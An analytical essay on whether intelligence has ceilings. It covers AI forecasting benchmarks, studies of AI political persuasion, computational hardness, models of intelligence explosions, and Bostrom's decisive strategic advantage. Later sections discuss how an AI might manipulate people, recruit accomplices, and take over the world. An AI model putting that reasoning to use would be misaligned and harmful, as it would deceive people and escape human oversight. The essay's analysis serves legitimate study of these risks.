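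The models were standard and similar to those in the original Challenge. Cantrell and colleagues did not test newer models that are first trained on many other tables of data, and they leave open how well these would do. They also cite a Dutch comparison in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than government records on a much larger population. The survey had asked people whether they intended to have children.

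Language models can use information that these tests left out. In *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than …* (2025), models used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict the writers' cognitive ability and education about as well as genetic data or expert assessments did, or better. An essay contains detail that is lost in a questionnaire with four possible answers, and until recently only a human reader could make much use of it. Predictions from survey answers can therefore have a much lower ceiling than predictions from everything written down about a person, though nobody could have foreseen the problem with Charles's basement from any of this information.

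### AI systems against the best human forecasters

AI has recently caught up with the best humans at forecasting elections, wars and economic figures, which depend on many people at once. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and a program generates the rest from regularly updated data, such as share prices and economic statistics.

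The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081, better than the best model's 0.101. The median forecast from members of the public had beaten every language model a year earlier, but had since fallen to 22nd place. The best models were improving by about 0.016 points a year. The institute's later *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* estimated that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. Superforecasters were a little more cautious. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that their median prediction, in a survey published in February 2026, was that AI would beat the benchmark by 2028.

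The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) ranks systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines forecasts from several models, so its success is partly due to information and computing rather than greater intelligence. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) makes the same distinction for results from the forecasting website Metaculus, where ordinary models were still far behind professional forecasters in May.

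The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in July 2024 and have not repeated the exercise. The institute statistically adjusts scores to compare them across different questions, but it acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with two-year-old human forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair, and the institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

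Metaculus avoids the problem by giving AI bots and ten of its professional forecasters the same new questions in the same season, and hiding the professionals' answers from the bots. It then compares the combined forecasts of the ten best bots with the professionals' combined forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question in each season, where zero means that the bots and the professionals did equally well.

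| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots made no clear progress against the professionals for a year, then almost the whole gap closed between mid-2025 and spring 2026. Neither of the last two results is distinguishable from a tie. Individual professionals still do well. In rankings that included both people and bots, they took nine of the top ten places in the spring and six in the summer, including the first four.

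Metaculus found that the professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots seemed relatively strong on numeric questions and weak on multiple-choice ones, although there were only nine multiple-choice questions. Adding more bots to the team did not help. In the summer, a team of all 274 scored −12.08 because the weaker bots lowered the average.

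Bots also do well in open competition. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, de Neufville, who has worked with one of the AI forecasting companies, had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

### Whether forecasting scores are near a ceiling

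If machines only tie with the best human forecasters, both could have reached a ceiling, or the machines could go on to do better, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. If an event has a true probability p, given everything anyone could know beforehand, even a perfect forecaster has an expected Brier score of p × (1 − p). On questions that all had a 9% chance of a yes, that would be about 0.08, the same as the superforecasters' score. If the answers were all knowable in advance, a perfect forecaster would score zero. Nobody knows how real questions divide between these cases.

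The Forecasting Research Institute says its benchmark is not saturated, because superforecasters are only a human reference point. On the questions that a program generates from data, 17 AI entries ranked above superforecasters in July. This early result supports the institute's view for those questions. On the Metaculus questions, the improvement from spring to summer was too small to distinguish from chance, so it fits either a plateau or continued progress.

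Market questions are a harder test because forecasters can see the market's current estimate. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analysed 527 ForecastBench entries and found that 442 did worse than the market price. None was demonstrably better than the market after allowing for the number of entries tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with Brier scores 0.022 and 0.017 lower (better) than the market's, though the superforecasters' figure is based on only 57 questions.

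Much of the other entries' skill came from the price. The benchmark runs some standard models with and without it. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, those models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored about 71 by copying the price.

Dominus's data also give a rough estimate of how much new information improves forecasts. The market price that forecasters see is ten days old by the time their forecasts are due. That price has a Brier score of 0.0843, compared with 0.0767 for the newer price. Ten days of news therefore improved the market's forecasts by 0.0076, about half of the best models' earlier yearly gain across all kinds of question. The comparison is loose because the questions differ, but it shows how much a forecaster's accuracy can depend on recent information.

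If several generations of stronger models, given the same news, stopped improving on new questions, that would be good evidence of a ceiling, but the record is too short so far. A more direct method may come from work at the Forecasting Research Institute with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). Unlike real events, a saved game can be replayed many times, so researchers can observe how often each outcome occurs and calculate the irreducible error for someone who knows only the saved position.

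Another reason the institute chose Freeciv is that researchers can replay a game with a single decision changed and compare the results. Planners usually need this kind of comparison, because they have to know what will happen if they do one thing instead of another. About a year before Alexander wrote, the institute had found that AI systems were significantly worse at these conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. The experts he consulted thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters on them. The parity on ForecastBench is therefore weaker evidence about planning than it may seem.

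People and machines have also been poor at forecasting AI itself. Alexander writes that both have underestimated its progress every year, and gives an example from the summer of 2026, when they put the chance of AI solving one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year at 5%. The techniques that work for elections and interest rates evidently left large errors here, so forecasts could have been better, even if nobody yet knew how to improve them.

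### Why better forecasts stop making money

A forecaster who trades on a prediction moves the price, which reduces the prediction's value. Suppose a share costs 100 and will be worth 104 when the company announces its results. The first trader to foresee this can gain up to 4 per share. As that trader and others with the same forecast buy, the price rises. Once it reaches 103, a new buyer can gain only 1 per share. If the research costs 1 per share, nobody else has a reason to do it.

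In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz concluded that market prices cannot contain all the information that is costly to gather. If they did, nobody would earn back the cost of gathering it, so traders would stop, and prices would no longer contain it. Some error therefore has to remain so that traders can profit from the research that keeps prices mostly accurate. When AI makes forecasts cheaper, prices should become more accurate, and a forecast that everyone can buy should earn less. A trader with better forecasts than everyone else can still profit, but only until rivals learn the same information from that trader's trades or from a better model of their own.

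*I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street earnings estimates* (Roberts, 2026) found that a system from the company Samaya beat analysts' estimates of quarterly earnings 40 times out of 50. If the two were equally good and the cases were independent, Samaya would win at least 40 times about once in 80,000 tests. The evidence is weaker than that because companies reporting in the same quarter share the same economy, but it suggests that analysts' estimates had substantial room for improvement. The better forecasts may still not have been profitable, because share prices may already have reflected something closer to Samaya's figures than to the analysts'.

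Dominus and Good Judgment both discuss a Financial Times test in which AI matched the market in predicting the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The newspaper thought this showed that AI lacked the judgement to see where the market was wrong. Another explanation is that the market was seldom wrong by much, since traders put a lot of money and effort into predicting these decisions.

### What makes an AI system persuasive

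Someone who can't predict what people will do may still be able to influence it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested political persuasion in three experiments with 76,977 participants. They had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues, then checked 466,769 factual claims the models made.

The experiments compared several ways to make a model more persuasive, each corresponding to a different kind of return. Using a larger model comes closest to increasing general intelligence. Extra training can teach a model of the same size to persuade, and a prompt can specify which strategy to use. Personalisation gives the model information about the person it is talking to.

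Training AI models for persuasion made them up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both helped more than personalisation or using a larger model. These gains are relative, so if a conversation would otherwise move someone's opinion by 6 points on a 100-point scale, a 51% increase would raise that to about 9 points and a 27% increase to about 7.6.

The models persuaded people mainly by quickly producing a lot of relevant information. This is evidence against the common fear that a vastly more intelligent system would persuade people by knowing exactly which words would work on each of them. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This is a weakness because people who check the claims, or hear from someone who has, may trust later ones less, though they have little chance to do either during a single conversation.

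The evidence on personalisation is less settled than the other results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which messages AI tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, and a later one in which personalisation had only small effects. It also notes that most research has covered public policy and used participants from Britain and the United States. One exception tested voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, and it also found that AI persuaded people mainly with facts and evidence.

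To find out how far AI is above the human level, researchers need strong human opponents. Earlier studies often used crowd workers, people who do small online tasks for pay. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) used 132 crowd workers as a baseline, then tested much better persuaders, including elite debaters. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, then had a text conversation with either a person or an AI system, chosen at random. The AI's strategy was to provide information, which earlier work had found most effective. The AI was more persuasive even though the human persuaders could prepare in advance and earn large cash bonuses, and some of the debaters received coaching that included feedback on how persuasive they had been.

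So trained people were not at the ceiling for this task, though no one knows how much higher it is. The text format also favored the machine, because a program can recall and write out evidence far faster than a person can type. Expert persuaders might do better face to face, or with someone who has known them for years.

### The prediction that AI will not greatly surpass trained people

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. In other words, they think well-organised people are already close to the best possible performance in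 both tasks.

A reply on LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, treats these claims by Narayanan and Kapoor as predictions that evidence has falsified or soon will. That is premature for forecasting. In both the spring and the summer of 2026, a team of ten professionals was level with the ten best bots on questions about a wide range of subjects. As the models improve in the coming seasons, the bots' score against the professionals should stay close to zero if Narayanan and Kapoor are right and become clearly positive if they are wrong. The score's rapid rise from −20 doesn't favour either side, because both expected AI to reach the human level or at least allowed for it.

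The evidence on persuasion contradicts a broad version of their claim, since AI has surpassed highly trained and well-paid people at changing opinions in text. But the participants gave up nothing when they moved a slider to show their opinion of a policy. Success at changing such opinions doesn't establish success at persuading someone to hand over their savings or betray an employer. A fairer test would put something at stake, for instance by having an AI system and a trained person each try to talk participants out of part of their payment.

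Narayanan and Kapoor also question comparing AI with unaided people. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than "people acting with the help of AI". Correspondence chess supports them to some extent, since players using engines draw with each other, although any of them would lose to an engine without that help. A team of professionals with access to Cassi's forecasts could always copy them, so it need never do much worse than Cassi. Persuasion is different, because the person who needs the help is the target. An AI assistant that checked claims during the conversation might help, but the target would have to choose to use it and trust it more than the persuader.

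### Chaos in the brain and influence over crowds

Heninger and Johnson give a reason why even a superintelligence might be unable to manipulate people reliably. Being able to predict how people will respond to anything they see or hear makes it easier to manipulate them. If chaos in the brain amplifies tiny uncertainties until they affect behaviour, some responses will be impossible to predict, making "precise, long-term control" over anyone harder to gain.

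Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically in some circumstances but not in others. Nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic, or whether atomic uncertainties grow enough to affect behaviour. Heninger and Johnson judge that chaos probably makes some important aspects of behaviour unpredictable, but they don't claim to have proved it.

Over years, the death of a parent or a desk in the basement can make a life unpredictable, so the argument doesn't depend on chaos in the brain. Over a few minutes, however, a persuader can respond to what the other person says and correct errors as they appear, without forecasting the whole conversation. This works only while contact lasts, so unpredictability protects people better against years of control than against being talked into a single bad decision.

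The unpredictability of individuals does little to protect a large group from persuasion. Lundberg and colleagues point out that researchers can estimate a group's average well even when individuals within it vary greatly. Suppose each of a million voters has a 50% chance of choosing a certain candidate, and a message raises this to 52%. The message adds 20,000 votes on average, while chance typically shifts the total by only about 500 if the voters decide independently. The persuader can then be almost certain of gaining votes overall without knowing whose vote will change.

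Voters don't decide independently. A scandal or a recession can move all of them at once, and averaging over more voters won't remove that shift. A rival campaign can also cancel the two points with its own message. The persuader still doesn't need an accurate model of anyone's brain.

A persuader who needs only one accomplice can also make use of numbers. If each person approached has a 1% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one of 300 agrees is

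1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%.

This again assumes that people respond independently, and it ignores the 299 or so who might report the attempt. Unpredictability protects people best when a plan depends on one particular person, such as the only guard with a key, doing one thing at the right time.

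## Hard problems and the returns to AI research

Some problems stay hard even when nothing about them is hidden, random or chaotic. A delivery driver who knows the distance between every pair of stops has all the information needed to find the shortest round trip. But the number of possible routes rises from 181,440 with 10 stops to about 6 × 10¹⁶ with 20.

Good methods avoid checking every route, but the best known method that always finds the shortest one still takes about twice as much work for each added stop. This is computational hardness, in which each further step multiplies the computation. If each stop multiplies the work by b, a computer that can carry out M operations can handle about

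n = (log M)/(log b)

stops. When b is 2, a thousandfold increase in computing power adds only ten stops. Returns to computing power are therefore logarithmic, like the returns to better measurement of a chaotic system.

A better method can help far more than a faster computer. With 10¹⁵ operations, the driver can handle about 50 stops if b is 2, but about 132 if a better method lowers b to 1.3. Handling 132 stops with the old method would take about 5 × 10²⁴ times as much computing.

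Nobody knows whether such a method exists, though most experts doubt it. The driver's problem is NP-hard, so a fast method that always solved it would also solve thousands of other problems that seem hard, and would settle the open P versus NP question. But for chess on boards of n by n squares, Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the work needed to find perfect moves grows exponentially with n, so no reasoner will ever find a fast general method.

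### Codes close to a proven limit

Engineers who send data over noisy channels know both their ceiling and how close they are to it. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that every such channel has a capacity, the highest rate at which anyone can send information with as few errors as they like. If noise flips one bit in ten at random, the capacity is

1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.53

bits of message for each bit sent, the same as the growth rate for Kelly's gambler with a wire that is right 90% of the time. A 1,000-bit message therefore takes at least about 1,880 transmitted bits, however clever the code. Simply sending every bit three times and taking a majority vote uses 3,000 and still gets 2.8% of them wrong.

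Shannon's proof showed that codes near the limit exist, but not how to decode them in a reasonable time. For decades, many engineers treated a lower rate as the practical limit. In 1993, Berrou, Glavieux and Thitimajshima introduced turbo codes, which needed less than 20% more signal power than Shannon's minimum. In 2001, Chung, Forney, Richardson and Urbanke simulated a code that needed less than 1% more than the minimum.

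No future engineer, however intelligent, can save more than the last 1% of power at the same data rate. They could still reduce the delay and the computing needed for decoding, which are both large because the 2001 code handled ten million bits at a time.

### Whether designing machines is like chess

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design even better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". A January 2018 post by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy offers the history of computer chess as a counterpoint. Over more than 30 years, computing power and algorithms improved exponentially, but the engines' Elo ratings rose in almost a straight line.

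The post asks what would happen if designing machines were like this. A machine with exponentially more intelligence would be only linearly better at designing its successor, so the rate of improvement would grow as the logarithm of intelligence I:

dI/dt = log I.

At time T, intelligence would then be roughly T log T, which rises barely faster than a straight line.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines the equation that recent models more often use, dI/dt = I^r (leaving out a constant). If r is 1, growth is exponential. Otherwise, starting from I₀, the solution is

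I = (I₀^(1−r) + (1 − r)t)^(1/(1−r)).

When r is below 1, intelligence grows without limit, but more slowly than an exponential. When r is above 1, the expression in the outer brackets shrinks to zero in a finite time, so intelligence goes to infinity. The table shows how long each tenfold increase takes, in arbitrary units.

| Rate of improvement | From 10 to 100 | From 100 to 1,000 | From 1,000 to 10,000 |
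|---|---|---|---|
| log I (natural logarithm) | 24 | 147 | 1,069 |
| I^½ | 14 | 43 | 137 |
| I | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| I² | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.0009 |

Intelligence grows without limit under all of these equations, even the logarithmic law, where each tenfold increase takes six or seven times as long as the one before.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects intelligence to become infinite. The equations also assume that improvement is continuous, whereas an AI system takes time to build its successor. If the first generation takes two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, infinitely many generations fit into four years. But if no generation can take less than a month, only six fit, and intelligence stays finite however much each one adds. Growth could still speed up dramatically before it settled into a fast exponential and then levelled off. Ord adds that it might level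 off well below the limits of intelligence itself, for example because hardware or training data is limited.

Ord also notes that Elo's logarithmic scale weakens the evidence from chess. Each 400-point gain multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten. If engines gained a steady 50 points a year, those odds would grow tenfold every eight years, so the same progress would be linear in Elo but exponential in the odds.

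The choice of scale can reverse the conclusion about self-improvement. If a machine's design skill is log I and each unit of skill adds a fixed number of points to intelligence, then intelligence grows as t log t, where t is time. If each unit adds a fixed percentage instead, dI/dt is proportional to I log I, and growth is faster than exponential. The history of chess ratings doesn't show which equation applies to designing machines. The Princeton post grants that nobody can be sure, although its author finds diminishing returns very plausible. It does show that Good was wrong to call an explosion "unquestionable".

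### Ways around hard problems

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern replies to arguments that computational hardness will keep AI weak. The writer Ramez Naam, for example, supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as its makers could then design a mind only √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as they are, which is about 70% of its own level. Gwern objects that the AI could produce a mind as intelligent as itself by copying itself. A more important objection is that Naam's argument holds computing power fixed, although a capable AI could acquire more.

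Gwern mainly argues that hardness results usually describe the worst case of a general problem, for a method that must always find the exact answer. People rarely need to solve every case exactly. Planners regularly solve large versions of the traveling salesman problem because real maps are easier than the worst possible ones, and researchers have found the exact shortest tour of one set of 85,900 places. Methods for special cases can also be faster. Sorting n items of any kind by comparing pairs takes about n log n steps, but a program that sorts only whole numbers of limited size can finish in about n steps.

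An approximate answer is often enough. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible route. They could calculate this limit without knowing the shortest route because they had proved that no route could be shorter than a certain length.

This example counters the claim that hard problems are out of reach, but it also shows a domain close to saturation. A vastly more intelligent planner could shorten that tour by at most about one part in 2,000. The planner could gain more by changing the problem, perhaps by moving a warehouse or combining two deliveries. Similarly, Gwern describes robots that navigate a warehouse easily once someone has put markers on the floor.

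Even a small improvement can be valuable in a competitive business. If a shipping company has revenue of 100 and costs of 97, cutting its costs by 1% raises its profit from 3 to 3.97, an increase of about a third. Gwern also uses brains as an example. A human has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat, and although each extra neuron probably contributed less than the one before, the human brain changed the world far more than the cat's did.

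These replies refute the idea that hardness alone makes greater intelligence useless. They don't show how large the gains would be, and Gwern accepts that a real estimate would need much more detailed analysis of particular tasks and resources.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues for diminishing returns but relies less on complexity theory. He argues that sustained explosive growth would be extraordinary, so the claim that it will happen needs strong evidence, while experience suggests that good ideas get harder to find. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also argues that a single slow part can hold up a whole process, and that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance.

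The chip example supports Thorstad's claim that each step gets harder. But the number of transistors kept doubling, because the industry kept hiring more researchers. If AI systems do the research, progress in AI increases the supply of researchers. The question is whether that supply grows fast enough to make up for the harder problems.

### Estimates of returns to AI software research

Economists compare these two effects by measuring how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. If efficiency more than doubles when total effort doubles, the same chips can do the work of more than twice as many researchers, and progress keeps accelerating. If efficiency less than doubles, progress slows.

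Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates this return at 1.07, just above the threshold. This is the annual growth rate of software efficiency (0.92) divided by that of research staff (0.86), both on a logarithmic scale. The uncertainty range is 0.45 to 2.52, so the data are consistent with either a slowdown or a rapid acceleration.

Tadepalli also lists earlier estimates, including 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The chess figure is a more direct test of the Princeton post's comparison than Elo ratings are. It is below the threshold, so progress would not sustain an explosion. But in the simplest version of the model, where researchers never duplicate each other's work, efficiency would still grow roughly as the fifth power of time, far faster than T log T.

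Efficiency is only one of Tadepalli's two conditions. AI also has to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, because otherwise those tasks hold up the rest. If AI work is free and unlimited but people must still do a share h of the tasks, research can go at most

(1/h)^(1/(1−σ))

times as fast as with people alone. Here σ measures how well extra work on some tasks can make up for too little on others. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the limit is about 6 times human speed when half the tasks are automated and about 370 times when 90% are. If σ is zero, so that every task is indispensable, the limits are only 2 and 10.

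Tadepalli estimates the return on this second condition at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. The threshold is again 1. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against treating that figure as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on which input values the simulations draw from. Better data on efficiency alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty.

The estimate leaves out some obstacles, including researchers' need for computing power to run experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that the effect of this limit depends on whether AI labour can replace those experiments. If it can't, adding AI researchers while hardware stays fixed eventually achieves almost nothing, much as faster thinking can't shorten a drug trial. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that most estimates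 come from years when computing power was growing fast. Some of the progress credited to software may have come from the extra hardware, so returns could be lower if hardware stopped growing. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's main training, so they could instead be too low.

A different calculation suggests the feedback is still too weak. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure AI ability with an index that combines many benchmarks. They calculate that progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate, from reports of how much AI helps engineers, that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared and has been rising lately.

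By that estimate, the feedback would need to be about 1.7 times as strong as it is now. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, cites the same model but concludes that the feedback would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong. Both estimates put present feedback below the threshold, but doubling it would be enough only by the first.

### What AI agents can do at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, describes AI research from inside a leading company. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises how often the company's agents completed, without help, the tasks researchers gave them.

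| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, and some of the improvement may have come from them learning to choose more suitable ones.

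Success also varied greatly between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports a 79% success rate for monitoring training runs but only 25% for complex inference code, which runs finished models for users. The remaining human tasks limit overall acceleration, so even perfect monitoring would speed up research little if researchers then spent most of their time waiting for other work.

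OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement. In the examples they discussed, they credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce important insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an advantage in ideas.

A faster rate of results would be stronger evidence than a higher share of completed tasks. According to The Rundown AI, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and faster progress on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to research with vaguer goals.

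Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human, and compares estimates of the length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. The estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

A constant gap of this kind would not affect Tadepalli's estimate, which uses only the rate at which task lengths grow. But Naam also finds that task lengths grew much more slowly inside OpenAI than the benchmark trend predicted. Tadepalli's second return could fall by about 70% before it dropped below the threshold, so slower growth would weaken the case for an explosion but not necessarily rule it out.

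### Old mathematical problems and new solutions

Second Thoughts leaves open whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at AI research. The answer depends partly on whether people often miss breakthroughs they could have found with the data they had. This is hard to check in AI research, because a new idea usually needs a new experiment. In mathematics, a proof needs no new data, so an AI solution to an old problem shows that people had missed something.

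Two such solutions came from linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan when the goal and all the limits are weighted sums. A factory might use it to decide how much of each product to make from limited labour and materials. The allowed plans form a polyhedron, a shape with flat faces and often thousands of dimensions, and one of its corners gives the best plan. The simplex method, developed in the 1940s, moves along the edges from corner to corner, improving the plan as it goes.

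On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to two problems in optimization. The researcher Sophie Huiberts calls them the field's two big open problems in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). One solution is a "strongly polynomial" algorithm for linear programming, which means it is efficient and the number of arithmetic steps it takes does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. The other disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a fairly short path of edges joins any two corners of a polyhedron. The proof passed verification in Lean, the computer proof checker.

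Both problems had been public for decades, and many capable mathematicians had tried and failed to solve them. A better reasoner with enough computing power could still make progress in the field, even though those failures might have suggested that there was little left to gain. But a company chose to announce these successes, so they don't show what share of old problems AI could solve.

The disproof also shows that no rule for choosing edges can make the simplex method efficient in every case, because on some polyhedra even the shortest path of edges is extremely long. The new algorithm shows that this is a limit of the simplex method, not of linear programming itself. Companies that use linear programming may notice little difference, because the simplex method is usually fast on their problems.

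AI has made smaller gains in the search for elliptic curves of high rank. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank measures how many independent solutions it has in whole numbers and fractions. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the record rose by only one over the next 18 years. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record from 29 to 32 between August and November 2026.

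That was much faster than before, but the searches used a technique that Elkies had pioneered 20 years earlier, and AI did not find a fundamentally better one. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a limit exists, as Shannon did for noisy channels, but a plateau in human progress doesn't prove one. Nobody has proved whether ranks have a maximum, so neither the long wait at 28 nor the record of 32 can show that the search is near its end.

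## What ceilings imply for a decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that whoever controls the first superintelligent machine would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, unless the machine took that advantage for itself. In his argument, one party first gets well ahead in AI, then turns that lead into abilities nobody else has, such as new weapons or the power to break into almost any computer, and finally uses those abilities before anyone catches up. Each step depends on greater intelligence continuing to bring greater results, and a different kind of ceiling could prevent that at each one.

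### From a lead in AI to control of the world

Whether one AI project gets far ahead of the others depends largely on how long its lead is compared with the time AI takes to go from human level to far beyond it. Bostrom looked at six technologies that the superpowers raced to develop in the twentieth century, including the atomic bomb and the satellite, and found that the runner-up was between one month and five years behind. If the AI transition took days, even a one-month lead would let the first project finish before the next one started. If it took decades, several projects would finish at about the same time.

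Bostrom also describes an intermediate case. Two projects are six months apart, and each needs a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. For the first nine months, improvement is slow because it still depends mostly on people and outside resources. Then the AI does most of its own improvement and reaches strong superintelligence in another three months. The leader gets there in month 12, three months before its rival's AI starts to speed up.

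That lead depends on a burst of self-improvement, which hard problems and slow experiments could prevent. Current estimates of the returns to AI research fall on both sides of the threshold for such a burst. Without a burst, the rival stays six months behind, but its opponent may be only modestly better.

To turn its lead into power, the AI needs to be very good at a strategically important task. Bostrom lists six such "superpowers": improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and earning money. Chaos and noise limit any strategy that relies on long forecasts. The unpredictability of individuals limits manipulation, and technology research has to wait for experiments. To act, the AI also needs materials and equipment, and its opponents may be able to force a stalemate.

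The power needed for a decisive strategic advantage depends on the world the leader faces. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference pages, notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today, and that domination may be much harder than destruction. A ceiling that rules out domination could therefore still allow a catastrophe.

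### Long-term plans and the intelligence of leaders

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people in many fields but doubt that it will be much better at running things. They divide work by how soon anyone can tell whether it is good. An engineer can test a program or a bridge design when it is finished, but nobody can be confident about a company's ten-year strategy until the company has carried it out. The further ahead a plan reaches, the more it depends on chaotic events and on the choices of many other people, until even the most sophisticated forecast is no better than a rule of thumb.

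Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, while AI runs the other entirely. If long-term planning has a low ceiling, the two firms should do about equally well. By the same reasoning, an AI that tried to take over the world would face people with powerful AI tools of their own. Its distinctive advantage would be long-term strategy, where Barak and Edelman expect extra information processing to add least.

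As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors averaged 7.4, members of parliament 6.4 and the chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees 6.7, though the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If fast information processing were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above the average.

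The evidence is weaker than it looks. The army's scale has an average of 5, a standard deviation of 2 and a maximum of 9, so no group could average 11, three standard deviations above the mean. Scores also rose with company size, from 5.8 for executives of companies with 10 to 24 employees to 6.7 for those with at least 250. More fundamentally, the tests compare people only with other people. Contacts, ambition and luck may matter more than the differences in intelligence among people, but a much larger difference could still outweigh them.

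A long-term plan also doesn't always need a long-term forecast, since a planner can correct it along the way. If one firm's weekly decisions make it grow 2% a week faster than its competitor, its size relative to the competitor grows by a factor of 1.02⁵², or about 2.8, in a year, even if nobody forecasts more than a week ahead. Barak and Edelman could answer that the firm with a human chief executive would use AI for its weekly decisions too. Their case therefore depends on people having tools as good as their opponent's, and on those tools acting in their interests.

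Readers of the essay raised two other objections. One pointed out that an AI needs to find only one kind of elaborate plan that works, so a general tendency towards diminishing returns doesn't settle the matter. Another said that scientists also pursue long-term goals. The mathematician Richard Hamilton, for instance, outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

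When Barak and Edelman wrote, their example of a successful language model was GPT-3, and reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. OpenAI's agents now complete some tasks that would take a person most of a working day. That horizon is much longer, but still far shorter than a ten-year strategy would require.

### Resources that take time to build

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bostrom suggests that it may have had, or been able to get, a decisive military advantage, but that using it could have meant a nuclear war with almost unthinkable consequences.

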